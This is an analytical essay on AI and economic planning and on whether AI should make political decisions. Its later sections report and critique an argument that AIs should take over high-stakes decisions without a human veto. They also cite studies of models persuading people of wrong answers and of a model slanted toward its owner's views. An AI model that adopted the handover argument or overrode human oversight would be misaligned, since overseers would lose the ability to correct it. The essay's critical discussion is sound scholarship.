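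In a 1993 paper, he and the economist Allin Cottrell defended labour time as the common unit of cost that Mises said planners would lack. The calculation is again a set of linear equations. If a unit of coal and a unit of steel each take one hour of direct work, adding the labour in their inputs brings the total to 2 hours 10 minutes for coal and 1 hour 50 minutes for steel. Cottrell and Cockshott argued that Western computers of the time could do this for an entire economy, and that consumers' choices could then guide production. Mises had objected that labour time ignores the scarcity of natural resources and treats an hour of skilled work like any other hour. Cottrell and Cockshott replied to both points, but nobody has yet run an economy on their system.

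Some later estimates were far more pessimistic. P2P Foundation's *Labour Algorithms* cites the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who suggested in 2012 that a desktop machine would need roughly a thousand years. The estimates differ so much partly because they cover different tasks. Shalizi meant a general method of finding the best plan, which takes far more work than solving the input-output equations. Even if none of the coefficients were zero, solving 12 million such equations by ordinary elimination would take about 10²¹ operations. The largest supercomputers can perform more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, so at full speed they would need about 20 minutes. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which is sympathetic to planning, reports that even opponents of planning now accept that computation should not be an issue.

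That goes slightly too far. A government deciding which of 300 possible power stations to build has 2³⁰⁰ combinations to choose from, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Uncertainty multiplies the work, because a plan for every contingency is much longer than a plan for one expected future. No foreseeable machine could check every possibility. It would have to use shortcuts, as human planners and investors do, but it could compare many more options. The third premise therefore looks true if it means that a machine could take far more links into account, but probably false if it means that a machine could always find the best plan.

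### A simulated contest

A machine that can calculate a plan may still not produce better results than a market. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026), a single-author preprint from June 2026, compares a planner with two markets in the same simulated economies, each with 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner receives slightly inaccurate figures for demand, solves *x* = *Ax* + *d*, and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms adjust their output and prices over ten rounds. The other market, called the meta-market, has smoother prices and more protection against shortages. A separate part of the program scores eleven kinds of failure, including unmet demand and corruption, and combines them into a single loss.

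The planner's mean loss over ten economies was 0.1018, compared with 0.2679 for the meta-market and 0.3072 for the ordinary market. The planner did better than both markets in all ten, and again in a hundred more economies that Fernández Salguero generated as a check.

He then explains why nobody should take this as evidence that planning works better than markets. The program assigns firms to sectors at random and lets no new ones enter, so in a representative economy 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm. The planner uses the table of input coefficients, while the firms never have to buy inputs from one another. The scoring rewards the supply of essential goods, and a special rule raises the planner's supply towards 94% of demand, while the markets have no such rule. The program also fixes the planner's rights violations at zero. Several of the checks it passes are simply set to "true", and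 most of the economies reserved for a final test are of the same types as the earlier ones. A test of whether people would report their needs honestly relies on a penalty chosen by the programmer and lacks the payments that would make honesty each person's best strategy.

He also notes that the scoring compares gross output with final demand. Suppose the coal-and-steel economy can make only 80 units of each good. Making them uses up 40 of each, leaving 40 for people who want 60. The scoring program would compare the 80 units made with the 60 wanted and record no shortage.

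The contest is therefore very weak evidence that a planner would beat a real market. The paper's evidence about computing is better. In a separate test with 2,600 sectors, the program ran 90 rounds of the input-output calculation in about 0.008 seconds. Fernández Salguero concludes that computation is not the binding constraint on planning, but the test covered only the linear equations, not the firms, the shocks or the gathering of data.

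### Whether the problem is undecidable

Some defenders of markets argue that faster computers would not help because the problem has no general solution. In *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026) translate the foundations of Mises's theory into formal logic. They then define CALC, the problem of deciding, for any economy their theory allows and any target, whether some feasible allocation reaches that target. They claim that CALC is *undecidable*, which means that no single program could give the right answer in every case.

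Komendarczyk and colleagues build on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. They say that, once they add production to their theory, it will contain an economy corresponding to every program and input. A general method for answering questions about economies would then also answer Turing's question, so no such method could exist. They only sketch this result and leave the proof to future work. A computer has checked other parts of their theory, but not this one.

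Even a complete proof would not rule out good plans. It would only rule out a method that works for every economy the theory allows, including strange ones designed to imitate computer programs. The theory also assumes that time never ends, whereas a real planner deals with one economy, a limited list of products and a deadline. If the number of possible plans is finite, a program could in principle check them all, however long that took, so the question has a computable answer. *Turing or Cantor* (2026) notes that undecidable problems in general can include many cases that a program can solve, and proposes measuring what share of the cases these are.

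CALC also requires an exact yes or no, whereas a planner can often accept a plan that is nearly right. The coal-and-steel calculation was only 0.06 units short after ten extra rounds, which is too little to leave anyone without heat. In linear programming, shadow prices set a limit on how well any plan could do. A planner can therefore stop when a plan is within 1% of that limit, because no other plan could be much better.

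The economist Robert Murphy made a different argument that calculating a plan is impossible, based on Georg Cantor's proof that some infinite sets are too large to list. Murphy thought that planners would have to list a price for every good that anyone might conceivably make, and that these prices would form such a set. In *Is Economic Planning Hypercomputational?*, Cottrell, Cockshott and Michaelson dispute both his mathematics and his picture of an economy. Their objection to his picture of an economy seems right, because no market has ever priced every conceivable good either.

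Undecidability is not a good argument for markets either. Cockshott treats a market as a physical process that a computer could in principle simulate. If he is right, no market can settle every case of CALC, because a program simulating that market could do the same, and the theorem rules out such a program.

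## Could a machine obtain the knowledge a plan needs?

The plan for coal and steel worked because every figure in the planners' table was right. Suppose the table gives 0.3 units of coal for each unit of steel, but the furnaces have aged and the true figure is now 0.4. The planners order 120 units of each good, as before. The mines use 24 units of coal and the steelworks burn 48 instead of 36, leaving 48 for people who wanted 60. To deliver 60, the planners should have ordered about 139 units of coal and 129 of steel, but even a faster computer could not have calculated those amounts from the outdated figure.

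The planners would notice the shortage, but they couldn't tell from its size which figure to correct, because people would also have got exactly 48 units if the mines had been using 0.3 units of coal, instead of 0.2, for each unit they dug. To find the wrong figure, somebody has to go and look, or install a meter. A table for a million products contains about a hundred million such figures, and many of them will change while the planners are collecting the rest.

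### Hayek's argument

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no single mind could have complete information about preferences and resources. If one did, he wrote, the problem of finding the best use of those resources would be "purely one of logic". In his view, economic problems arise only because circumstances change, so an economy does well mainly by adapting quickly. The people who first learn of a change are usually on the spot. One of them knows that a machine is idle, another that a ship is about to sail half empty. A central board could use such knowledge only if it arrived in time and in a usable form. But the board would have to work from statistics, which lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. Hayek concluded that the people who have the knowledge must make the decisions that depend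 on it.

Those people still need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought they could learn enough from prices. A canning firm uses less tin when the price rises, whether the cause is a mine closing or somebody finding a profitable new use for the metal.

Some people have hoped that computers would make this argument obsolete. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, quote the economist Daron Acemoglu, who asked whether Hayek would have been happy with central planning if planners had vastly more computing power. Hayek's 1945 argument implies that he would not, because planners would have to obtain the knowledge before they could compute with it. But machines can also gather information, which weakens some of the obstacles Hayek described more than others. The knowledge he had in mind is dispersed among millions of people, much of it is useful only for a moment,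 and some of it is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully state it.

Technology has weakened the first two obstacles a good deal. In 1945 a clerk who wanted a national figure for screws had to add together screws of every size in every warehouse, and the total was out of date before anyone read it. A computer can keep a separate record of each box and update it whenever the box moves. Hayek's claim that knowledge of time and place "by its nature cannot enter into statistics" was partly about the statistics of his day. Tacit knowledge is harder to collect, because a faster reporting system doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to report.

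### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". Very few cyclists, for example, can explain how they keep their balance. Alex Chalmers gives a commercial example in *AI won't fix central planning*, a March 2026 Cosmos Institute essay. A business owner asks his bank manager to extend a loan, and she senses that something is wrong. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and small differences from earlier meetings, but she experiences these cues as a single impression and couldn't list them for a planner.

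Others might still be able to acquire what the bank manager knows. Polanyi thought that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill. He was right about theory, but self-driving cars learned from examples instead. Chalmers raises this case himself and answers that driving is mostly a matter of seeing and reacting in a narrow range of situations, whereas the bank manager interprets people, knows the local community and stands to lose her reputation if she is wrong. Any recording of the meeting would also be selective, because somebody would have decided to keep the transcript and the accounts but not the handshake.

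These differences are real, but they don't show that a machine would make worse loans. The bank manager's impressions are selective too. A bank could compare the loans she approves with those a model approves and see which borrowers default. A reader who replied to Cosmos Institute remarked that forecasts of what AI will stay bad at have held up poorly over the past ten years. That is a fair reason to be cautious about such forecasts, but it doesn't show that machines will master lending.

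Customer support provides better evidence. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies and was trained on the company's past conversations. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour. Less experienced agents gained most, apparently because the assistant had learned habits of the best agents that nobody had written down. But these agents worked by typing, so the company had a complete record of what they said and whether it worked. A farmer who knows that one corner of a field drains badly leaves no such record. A machine's chances of acquiring tacit knowledge probably depend more on whether using that knowledge leaves a record than on whether people can describe it.

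### Two cafés and a headquarters

If machines can extract such knowledge, the person on the spot may no longer be the right person to decide. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) examines this with a model of a business that has two local managers and a headquarters, such as a chain of cafés. The parties first settle who owns each café's assets, such as its ovens. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds. Each party's share depends on what it could have earned without the others, so a manager who owns her ovens can bargain by threatening to carry on alone.

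Two numbers describe the business. The *coordination multiplier*, λ (at least 1), is the factor by which extra effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés' assets together. The *local autonomy parameter*, α (between 0 and 1), is the share of the value of a manager's extra effort that she could still produce without headquarters.

Suppose one more hour spent learning local tastes would let a manager add $60 to the proceeds when she works with headquarters and her own café's assets. The hour would bring in $12 if she worked alone (α = 0.2) and $108 if headquarters directed both cafés' assets (λ = 1.8). Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by the *Shapley value*, which pays each party the average of what it would add across every order in which the three parties could join the business. They also assume that the two managers cannot work together without headquarters.

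In half of the possible orders, the manager arrives before headquarters and has to work alone. These orders add half of $12, or $6, to her reward for the hour if she owns her assets, and nothing if headquarters owns them. In one order out of six, she joins headquarters before the other manager arrives. This adds a sixth of $60, or $10, if she owns her assets, and a sixth of $108, or $18, if headquarters owns everything. In the remaining orders she arrives last, and ownership makes no difference. The part of her reward that depends on ownership is therefore $18 under central ownership and $16 under local ownership.

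In general, central ownership rewards her better when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

λ > 1 + 3α

With α = 0.2, the condition requires λ to exceed 1.6. The managers receive only part of what their effort produces, so they tend to do too little, and rewarding them more will usually produce more. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to make an effort when it owns everything. Central ownership is therefore better whenever the condition holds, and it may be better even when the condition fails. If λ is only 1.5, the manager gets $15 instead of $16 and will do slightly less, but headquarters may do enough extra to make up for it.

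The result reverses when local knowledge cannot be transferred. Headquarters can own the second café's ovens, but it cannot use them without the second manager's knowledge. The multiplier then no longer affects the first manager's dealings with headquarters, and owning the assets no longer makes headquarters more motivated. The managers should own them, however large λ is.

| Case, with α = 0.2 | Manager's reward if headquarters owns the assets | Manager's reward if she owns hers |
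|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.8, local knowledge can be transferred | $18 | $16 |
| λ = 1.5, local knowledge can be transferred | $15 | $16 |
| Any λ, local knowledge stays with the manager | $10 | $16 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig regard the last case as a formal version of Hayek's argument. They think AI will move many businesses out of that case by codifying local knowledge, or turning it into records and models that headquarters can copy. A shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn this from its checkout data.

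They also consider how much headquarters can keep track of. With *N* managers and a headquarters that can process the affairs of only *K* of them, and with managers who are all alike, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, λ must exceed 2.4 if headquarters can follow half the cafés, but only 1.2 if it can follow them all. AI therefore favours the centre both by making local knowledge transferable and by raising *K*.

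This is a careful account of who should decide once knowledge can be transferred, but a weaker answer to Hayek. In the model, λ is never below 1, so central direction cannot do damage even if headquarters misunderstands what the tills record. When knowledge stays with the managers, the drawback of central ownership is that they make less effort, whereas Hayek was at least as worried that headquarters would give them the wrong orders.

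### Larger firms or better-equipped small ones

Some of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence goes back to the 1980s, when the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores by satellite in 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each store stocked. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017, while the share of the four largest firms rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Companies that invest heavily in information technology have also tended to grow, mainly in sales rather than staff.

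All of this fits the model, but most of it happened before modern AI. Chains can also grow through mergers or cheap imports. Market shares don't show who makes decisions inside a firm, and only the Mrs. Fields and Walmart cases show a headquarters taking decisions away from local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that past trends may not continue.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe forces that would keep decisions local. AI systems can fail in rare situations for which there is little data. A rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth. Machines could not foresee every contingency in their contracts with one another, and laws may require a human pilot or judge however capable machines become. They expect such cases to account for a shrinking share of the economy, though they say local decisions may work better in times of turbulence or innovation. This exception is large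 if Hayek was right that economic problems arise only from change.

In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb questions which way the knowledge will flow. He points out that in many franchises the tacit knowledge is at headquarters, where people understand marketing and supply chains, while the local owner follows a manual. AI could give a local owner the head-office skills to forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. In the model, this would raise α. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.6, λ would have to exceed 2.8 instead of 1.6 for the condition to guarantee that central ownership is better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can also transfer knowledge outwards, but they expect the centre to keep its advantage where assets depend heavily on one another.

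The customer-support study fits Goldfarb's account fairly well, because the best agents' knowledge reached novices who still dealt with customers themselves. He also expects AI to spread widely, as personal computers and mobile phones did, and notes that 40% of American adults under 65 were already using generative AI by late 2024. But a widely used tool can still have a single supplier. Acemoglu (2023) warned that a large share of humanity might come to get its information from the same model, and thought regulation might be necessary to keep the use of information decentralised. If a thousand independent café owners all order whatever one company's model recommends, that model is making most of their decisions, even though they still own their businesses.

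### Why people would misreport

People may also withhold knowledge they could easily state. Suppose the steelworks needs 0.3 units of coal for each unit of steel, but its manager reports 0.4. The planners now order 139 units of coal and 129 of steel. The steelworks receives about 51 units of coal, uses 39 and has nearly 13 to spare. Even a manager who isn't corrupt might do this, because a hidden reserve protects her if a delivery is late. In *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), the economist Joseph Berliner drew on interviews with Soviet émigrés to describe managers who asked for more supplies than they needed and understated what their factories could produce. They called the margin a safety factor.

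Fernández-Villaverde (2020), in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, considers it part of the most serious obstacle to planning by machine that information is dispersed and the people who have it lack the incentive, and often the ability, to disclose it to a planner. They have an incentive to mislead the planner because their reports determine what they receive. A manager has reason to exaggerate her need for coal to a planner who allocates it, but not in a university survey.

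A machine could check the reports by comparing similar steelworks, reading their meters and looking for figures that don't add up, and it would probably catch many crude lies. But a meter records how much coal a steelworks burns, not the minimum it needs, so a manager who expects an inspection can burn the surplus to hide it.

Another reply comes from *mechanism design*, the study of rules under which people do best by being honest. *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, a post by the economist Lynne Kiesling on Knowledge Problem, traces the field to Leonid Hurwicz, who had studied under Hayek. In a simple case, factories submit sealed bids for a crane, and the highest bidder gets it but pays the second-highest bid. Each factory does best to bid what the crane is worth to it, because if it bids more it may overpay, and if it bids less it may lose the crane at a price it would gladly have paid.

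Factories have a reason to bid honestly in this auction only if they have budgets and care about what is left in them, so a planner who relied on such auctions would have brought back something close to profits. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what a good is worth to them, and it is uncertain whether they should trade, no voluntary scheme can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. That theorem applies to markets as well. People hide what they know in any economy, but in a market a steelworks usually has to pay for the coal it orders, which discourages it from ordering more than it needs.

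*Max*, a thought experiment about an AI with unlimited computing power, similarly concludes that if the AI planned by assigning quantities to each factory, misreporting and poor incentives would damage its plans however fast it calculated. It might avoid much of this problem by setting prices instead.

### Knowledge that comes from trying things

Some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody tries something, so people couldn't report it even if they were perfectly honest and articulate. In a 1968 lecture, later translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek described competition as a way to find out facts that would otherwise remain unknown, including which goods are worth making. Chalmers gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony's co-founder, Akio Morita, launched in 1979 even though the company's own surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record.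 Chalmers argues that no survey could have settled the matter, since people came to want the Walkman partly because it existed. Similarly, Kiesling doesn't know what she would pay for a can of sparkling water until she is thirsty and standing in front of one.

A planning machine might also lose the data it had learned from. Walmart can forecast sales of ice cream because shoppers keep choosing between ice cream and other things at various prices. If a plan settled what every shop stocked and every household received, the machine would have far fewer choices to learn from. Fernández-Villaverde adds a problem that the economist Robert Lucas identified in 1976. People act on what they expect the government to do, so a large change of policy, such as replacing markets with a plan, can make their past behaviour a poor guide to what they will do next.

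Some of the evidence against machine prediction is weaker than it first appears, because people face the same limits. Fernández-Villaverde notes that the United States had only 292 reliable quarterly figures for national output between 1947 and 2019, while by his rule of thumb a complex neural network needs about ten million examples. Human central bankers have the same 292 figures. *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) summarises the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's doubt that AI could ever collect enough data to predict a system whose parts influence one another. Investors can't predict such a system either. They have an advantage only as a group, because thousands of them can bet on different forecasts and the economy doesn't depend on any single one being right.

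A planner could copy this by running its own trials. The Walkman gives the idea some support, since Sony was itself a hierarchy and Morita used his position in it to overrule his colleagues. But if he had given in, another firm could still have made a portable player. A planner could get the same protection only by giving resources to people whose ideas it expected to fail and letting them proceed without its approval. The part of the economy in which they worked would then no longer be following the plan.

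Nobody knows how much discovery a planned economy would lose. Fernández Salguero's simulation of a planner and two markets cannot help, because it did not give them a common discovery problem. Hayek conceded that an economy could produce more than a market does if one computer held all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire. He also said that nobody can measure how well competition finds things out, since that would require knowing in advance what there was to find. He thought history settled the matter in competition's favour, but no planner in the history available to him had anything like a superintelligence's abilities. Chalmers would reply that the burden of proof lies with the planners. That seems right for anyone proposing to abolish markets, because a firm that backs the wrong product loses its own money, while a country that dismantled its price system might find it very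 hard to rebuild.

### From firms to countries

Walmart does its internal planning within a market, which a planned economy would lack. It buys from suppliers who can sell to others, compares its costs with those of rivals, and can close a store that loses money. Goldfarb has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and command economies from a model of a firm. He points out that the same reasoning would let someone conclude from his own examples that AI will bring a new age of democratic capitalism.

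Firms and countries also differ in their aims. In his lecture, Hayek contrasts an organisation, in which everyone serves one ranking of goals, with a market, in which people pursue conflicting goals. A café chain can tell its software to maximise profit, but a country has no equivalent instruction to give, so somebody must decide how much a railway and a hospital each matter before a machine can choose between them.

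A reader replied to Chalmers that these objections rule out planning everything but allow far more centralisation than exists today, and that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig claim no more than that. The reply seems correct. A machine could run the electricity grid, a health service's purchasing and a dozen very large companies, and still learn a good deal from prices in the markets around them.

*Max* favours an arrangement that would require even less knowledge. The machine would leave buying and selling to people and add taxes or subsidies to market prices to correct for harms such as pollution. It would not need to know how little coal a steelworks could manage with, because the managers would work that out when coal became more expensive. But it would need a figure for the harm done by a tonne of smoke. Another of Chalmers's readers observed that Amazon and Walmart are too easy a model for an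 economy because they can price everything they handle, whereas nobody sells clean air. The machine could estimate how many people the smoke would make ill, but it could not work out from market prices alone how much weight to give their illness against cheaper steel.

Complete knowledge would not guarantee good decisions either. Acemoglu calls the hope for "AI socialism" only a superficial challenge to Hayek, partly because it ignores what planners might want. About five million Ukrainians died of famine in the early 1930s, and he argues that Stalin knew enough and used what he knew to take as much grain from the region as he could, rather than miscalculating; better information could have let him take more.

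## Could a machine make better political judgments?

People who think a machine would make better political decisions than politicians usually have one of three advantages in mind. Suppose a city is considering a daily charge on cars entering its centre. A machine might predict more accurately how much traffic the charge would remove. It might decide without favouring the mayor's brother, who owns a car park. Or it might judge more wisely whether cleaner air justifies charging nurses who drive to night shifts because no buses run. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a machine that forecasts traffic very well may still be no help in deciding what is fair to the nurses.

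### Predicting what a policy will do

One argument for machine judgment is that human experts predict politics poorly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about twenty years. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better than most of the experts. A machine can also read far more past studies than any official. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, such as how much a message would change people's opinions. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, where 1 would be perfect. It did about as well on experiments that were still unpublished when its training ended, though it tended to overestimate the effects.

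Other results are less impressive. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes a test in which researchers fixed the design and the AI agents before collecting people's choices between two options in a series of games. People split fairly evenly in most games, but an unmodified AI leaned towards the same option in nearly all of them, with an average error of 0.259 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving agents instructions based on economic theory reduced the error by about a fifth, to 0.206, while tuning without a theory did not help.

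Neither test involved a real policy. A city could get better evidence by collecting sealed forecasts from a machine and its own officials before every large decision, then comparing their records after several years. It would learn only about the policies it adopted, since nobody would see what the rejected ones would have done. The machine would not need any power to take part. Better prediction is mainly a reason to take a machine's advice, because a council can read a good forecast and still make the decision itself.

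### No relatives and no re-election

Impartiality is a stronger reason to give a machine power, because a mayor who wants to protect his brother's car park can ignore good advice. A machine has no family and no campaign to pay for. Researchers could test its impartiality by giving it pairs of cases that differ only in who benefits, such as road repairs in a district that voted for the government and in one that did not, and checking whether its decisions change.

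A machine with no interests of its own can still serve someone else's. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. A slant can also be unintended. In a 2025 study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, about 10,000 Americans rated 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. A perceived slant isn't necessarily an error, but a machine would not end faction if half the country thought it belonged to the other side.

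Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, shows how a complaint about elected politicians can become an argument for machine rule. He starts with the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's view that voters cannot follow every issue their representatives deal with, which lets wealthy interests gain control of those representatives, a problem Guerrero calls *capture*. Guerrero would replace elected generalists with single-issue legislatures, such as one for farming and another for tax. Each would have about 300 members, drawn by lot for three-year terms, with a hundred replaced every year. Bribing one member would buy only a little influence over one policy for a short time. Guerrero expects such bodies to respond better to public opinion and to govern better.

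Slater then imagines an AI called Landru, which designs laws using surveys and social media. It can respond to a change in public opinion at once and doesn't need years to learn about farming. Politicians start to copy its proposals. When one of them ignores it, with bad results, angry citizens vote to have its proposals adopted automatically. If responsiveness and good government were all that mattered, people who accepted Guerrero's case for the lottery would have to prefer Landru.

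Slater notes that Guerrero never claims these are the only two standards, and concludes that they leave out the principle that people should authorise the decisions that shape their lives. An employer can feel wronged if her assistant orders new furniture without asking, even if she would have ordered the same chairs. Slater would therefore let an AI draft laws, as long as the public votes regularly and has access to reasons that at least some people can understand and explain to the rest. Whether good judgment could ever give a machine the authority to govern without those votes is a question about legitimacy.

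The argument for moving from legislatures chosen by lottery to rule by Landru is weaker than Slater's thought experiment suggests, because he stipulates that Landru behaves ethically. Guerrero's legislatures resist capture because each member has little power, but Landru has all of it. Slater cites the political philosopher Lachlan Umbers, who objects that wealthy interests could still influence the experts who advise Guerrero's legislators. Wealthy interests could also influence Landru through the company that trains it, and they would need to succeed only once.

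### Votes, data or the machine's own judgment

A governing machine need not follow public opinion the way Landru does. Lechterman distinguishes three ways AI could enter politics. The first, which he calls augmented electoral democracy, changes how citizens are represented. A chatbot called Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and developers in New Zealand built another, SAM, with a similar aim. Lechterman objects that elected politicians also have to negotiate compromises, manage staff and sit on committees, which chatbots could not do without supervision, though he allows that a more advanced AI agent might. The physicist César Hidalgo would instead give every citizen a personal bot that would learn its owner's views and negotiate laws with everyone else's bots.

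Something close to Hidalgo's bots already exists on a small scale. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website on which an AI agent interviews its user and then takes part in debates while the user is away. The agent writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks proposed joint statements. Across 140 debates, agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked from memory than when they had first interviewed their users about the topic. Average similarity within a debate was 0.745 from memory and 0.649 after a topic interview, on a measure where 1 means identical in direction. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same four words. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may differ from those who don't. Still, the agents seem to have filled gaps in their information about users with the model's own views.

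Lechterman's second type, *data democracy*, comes from the writer Jamie Susskind. It would infer what people want from their journeys, purchases, searches and even metabolic rates. But people's behaviour includes impulse buying and hours of scrolling that they regret. A council could learn from phone records how many people drive into the city, but not whether they would vote for a charge that made them stop. Many people also change their minds after hearing other people's reasons, and they would have little chance to do so under either Hidalgo's or Susskind's system.

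The third type, *algocracy*, avoids these difficulties by letting the machine follow its own view of justice and the common good. The machine would consider what citizens want, but could disregard wishes it judged cruel or ignorant. Algocracy therefore depends most on the claim that a machine could reason better about values.

### The argument for handing over the largest decisions

That claim has a recent defender in Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog and was a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI and the long-run future. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, and that they should change their values when moral arguments justify it. He gives three reasons:

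1. Developers can design AIs to be virtuous, while evolution was indifferent to whether humans were.
2. A superintelligence would understand difficult problems better than people do.
3. During very rapid technological change, people may be too slow to decide at all.

He is most interested in moral mistakes. Nearly every past society oppressed some group or tortured prisoners, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to have made no comparable mistake. Ours may be ignoring the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never considered, or mistreating future digital minds, if computers can have feelings. If technology lets us settle other planets, such a mistake could affect far more beings than have ever lived.

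He thinks better advice would not be enough, because people ignore moral advice that asks a lot of them. Many who conclude that eating meat is wrong still eat it. People would be least likely to accept advice about their worst errors, since they would already have corrected the errors they did not mind correcting. He compares a human veto over a wise superintelligence to letting a beginner veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves.

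He does not think today's models are ready. He wants strong evidence that an AI is aligned and has no hidden schemes. It should be intelligent enough for the decisions it is given, good at philosophy and willing to revise its values. Its preferences should be stable unless it has a good reason to change them, and he says current models' preferences are not yet stable in this way. It should also have made good decisions where less was at stake, for instance by running a company. Ideally, an early handover would be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. Governments could also require the leading companies' models to agree on a plan before anyone carried it out.

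The chess comparison assumes what he needs to show. Everyone agrees on what it means to win at chess, so results can prove that Carlsen is the better player. But people who disagree about a congestion charge often agree on the traffic forecast and disagree about what would count as a good result. His points about intelligence and speed could also support a much smaller handover, one that doesn't require a machine to discover moral truths. *How do we more safely defer to AIs* proposes letting AIs manage the dangers of powerful AI while people keep control of longer-run matters. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AIs might negotiate better than people, partly because each side could inspect the other's code.

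Some readers who replied to Forethought were more worried about the AIs' owners. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that a handover could happen gradually if countries gave digital minds political rights, because those minds would come to outnumber human voters. A reader answered that powerful people could then produce as many loyal voters as they needed. Bentham's Bulldog replied that AIs under a corporation's control would not be the virtuous ones he has in mind. But as the reader pointed out, the corporation could make them virtuous, wait for the handover, and then change them.

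A different reader thought the plan might be self-defeating. If human values are mistaken, an AI aligned with them has no reason to endorse the correct ones, and if it adopted the correct ones anyway, it would no longer be aligned with the people it serves. The plan can avoid this only if alignment means giving people what they ought to get, even when they want something else. Developers could not then check alignment by asking people whether they approved, and would need another way to recognise good moral reasoning.

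### Checking moral reasoning

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He argues that people already know many things they cannot verify, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago, even though evolution selected them for reproduction and not for philosophy. He thinks an AI trained to think clearly might go much further, especially since philosophy requires few slow experiments. He offers no calculation behind the 60%, and one of his readers challenged him to name the most recently discovered moral truth and the evidence for it.

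In one of his plans, human philosophers would grade AIs on how well they reason, regardless of their conclusions, and developers would use the grades to build a better AI. That AI would grade the next one, and so on. The plan requires each evaluator to recognise reasoning better than its own. People can sometimes do this. Many readers can see that Derek Parfit was an outstanding moral philosopher, though they could not have written his books.

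Experiments offer evidence on both sides. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two AI models argued for opposite answers to a question about a story the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. But the debaters could support their claims with verified quotations from the story, and ethics has no agreed text to quote from. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in the same year that training a model on human approval could make it more persuasive without making it more accurate. People with limited time to check its work became more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24% in a reading task and 18% in a programming task.

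If that happened on the ladder, each AI could pass on its mistakes to the next in a more convincing form. If each rung has a 90% chance of producing a real improvement, the chance that ten in a row do so is only about 35%. On a Forethought podcast, the researcher Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. He and Adelstein also discussed the opposite failure, in which people reject conclusions that seem weird and so end up with AIs whose morality is respectable but mediocre.

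Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several AIs and trusting the answers on which they agree. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they make their mistakes independently. If three AIs each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. If all three have learned the same errors, a unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time.

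Existing models share many errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in 2025. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and the more accurate models made especially similar errors even if different companies had built them. Low and colleagues found that agents run by users on their own systems, presumably with a wider variety of models, had an average opinion similarity of 0.747, which was as high as among the website's own agents. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so a moral prejudice common in that text could easily look like a consensus. Agreement would be more convincing among AIs that had learned from different sources.

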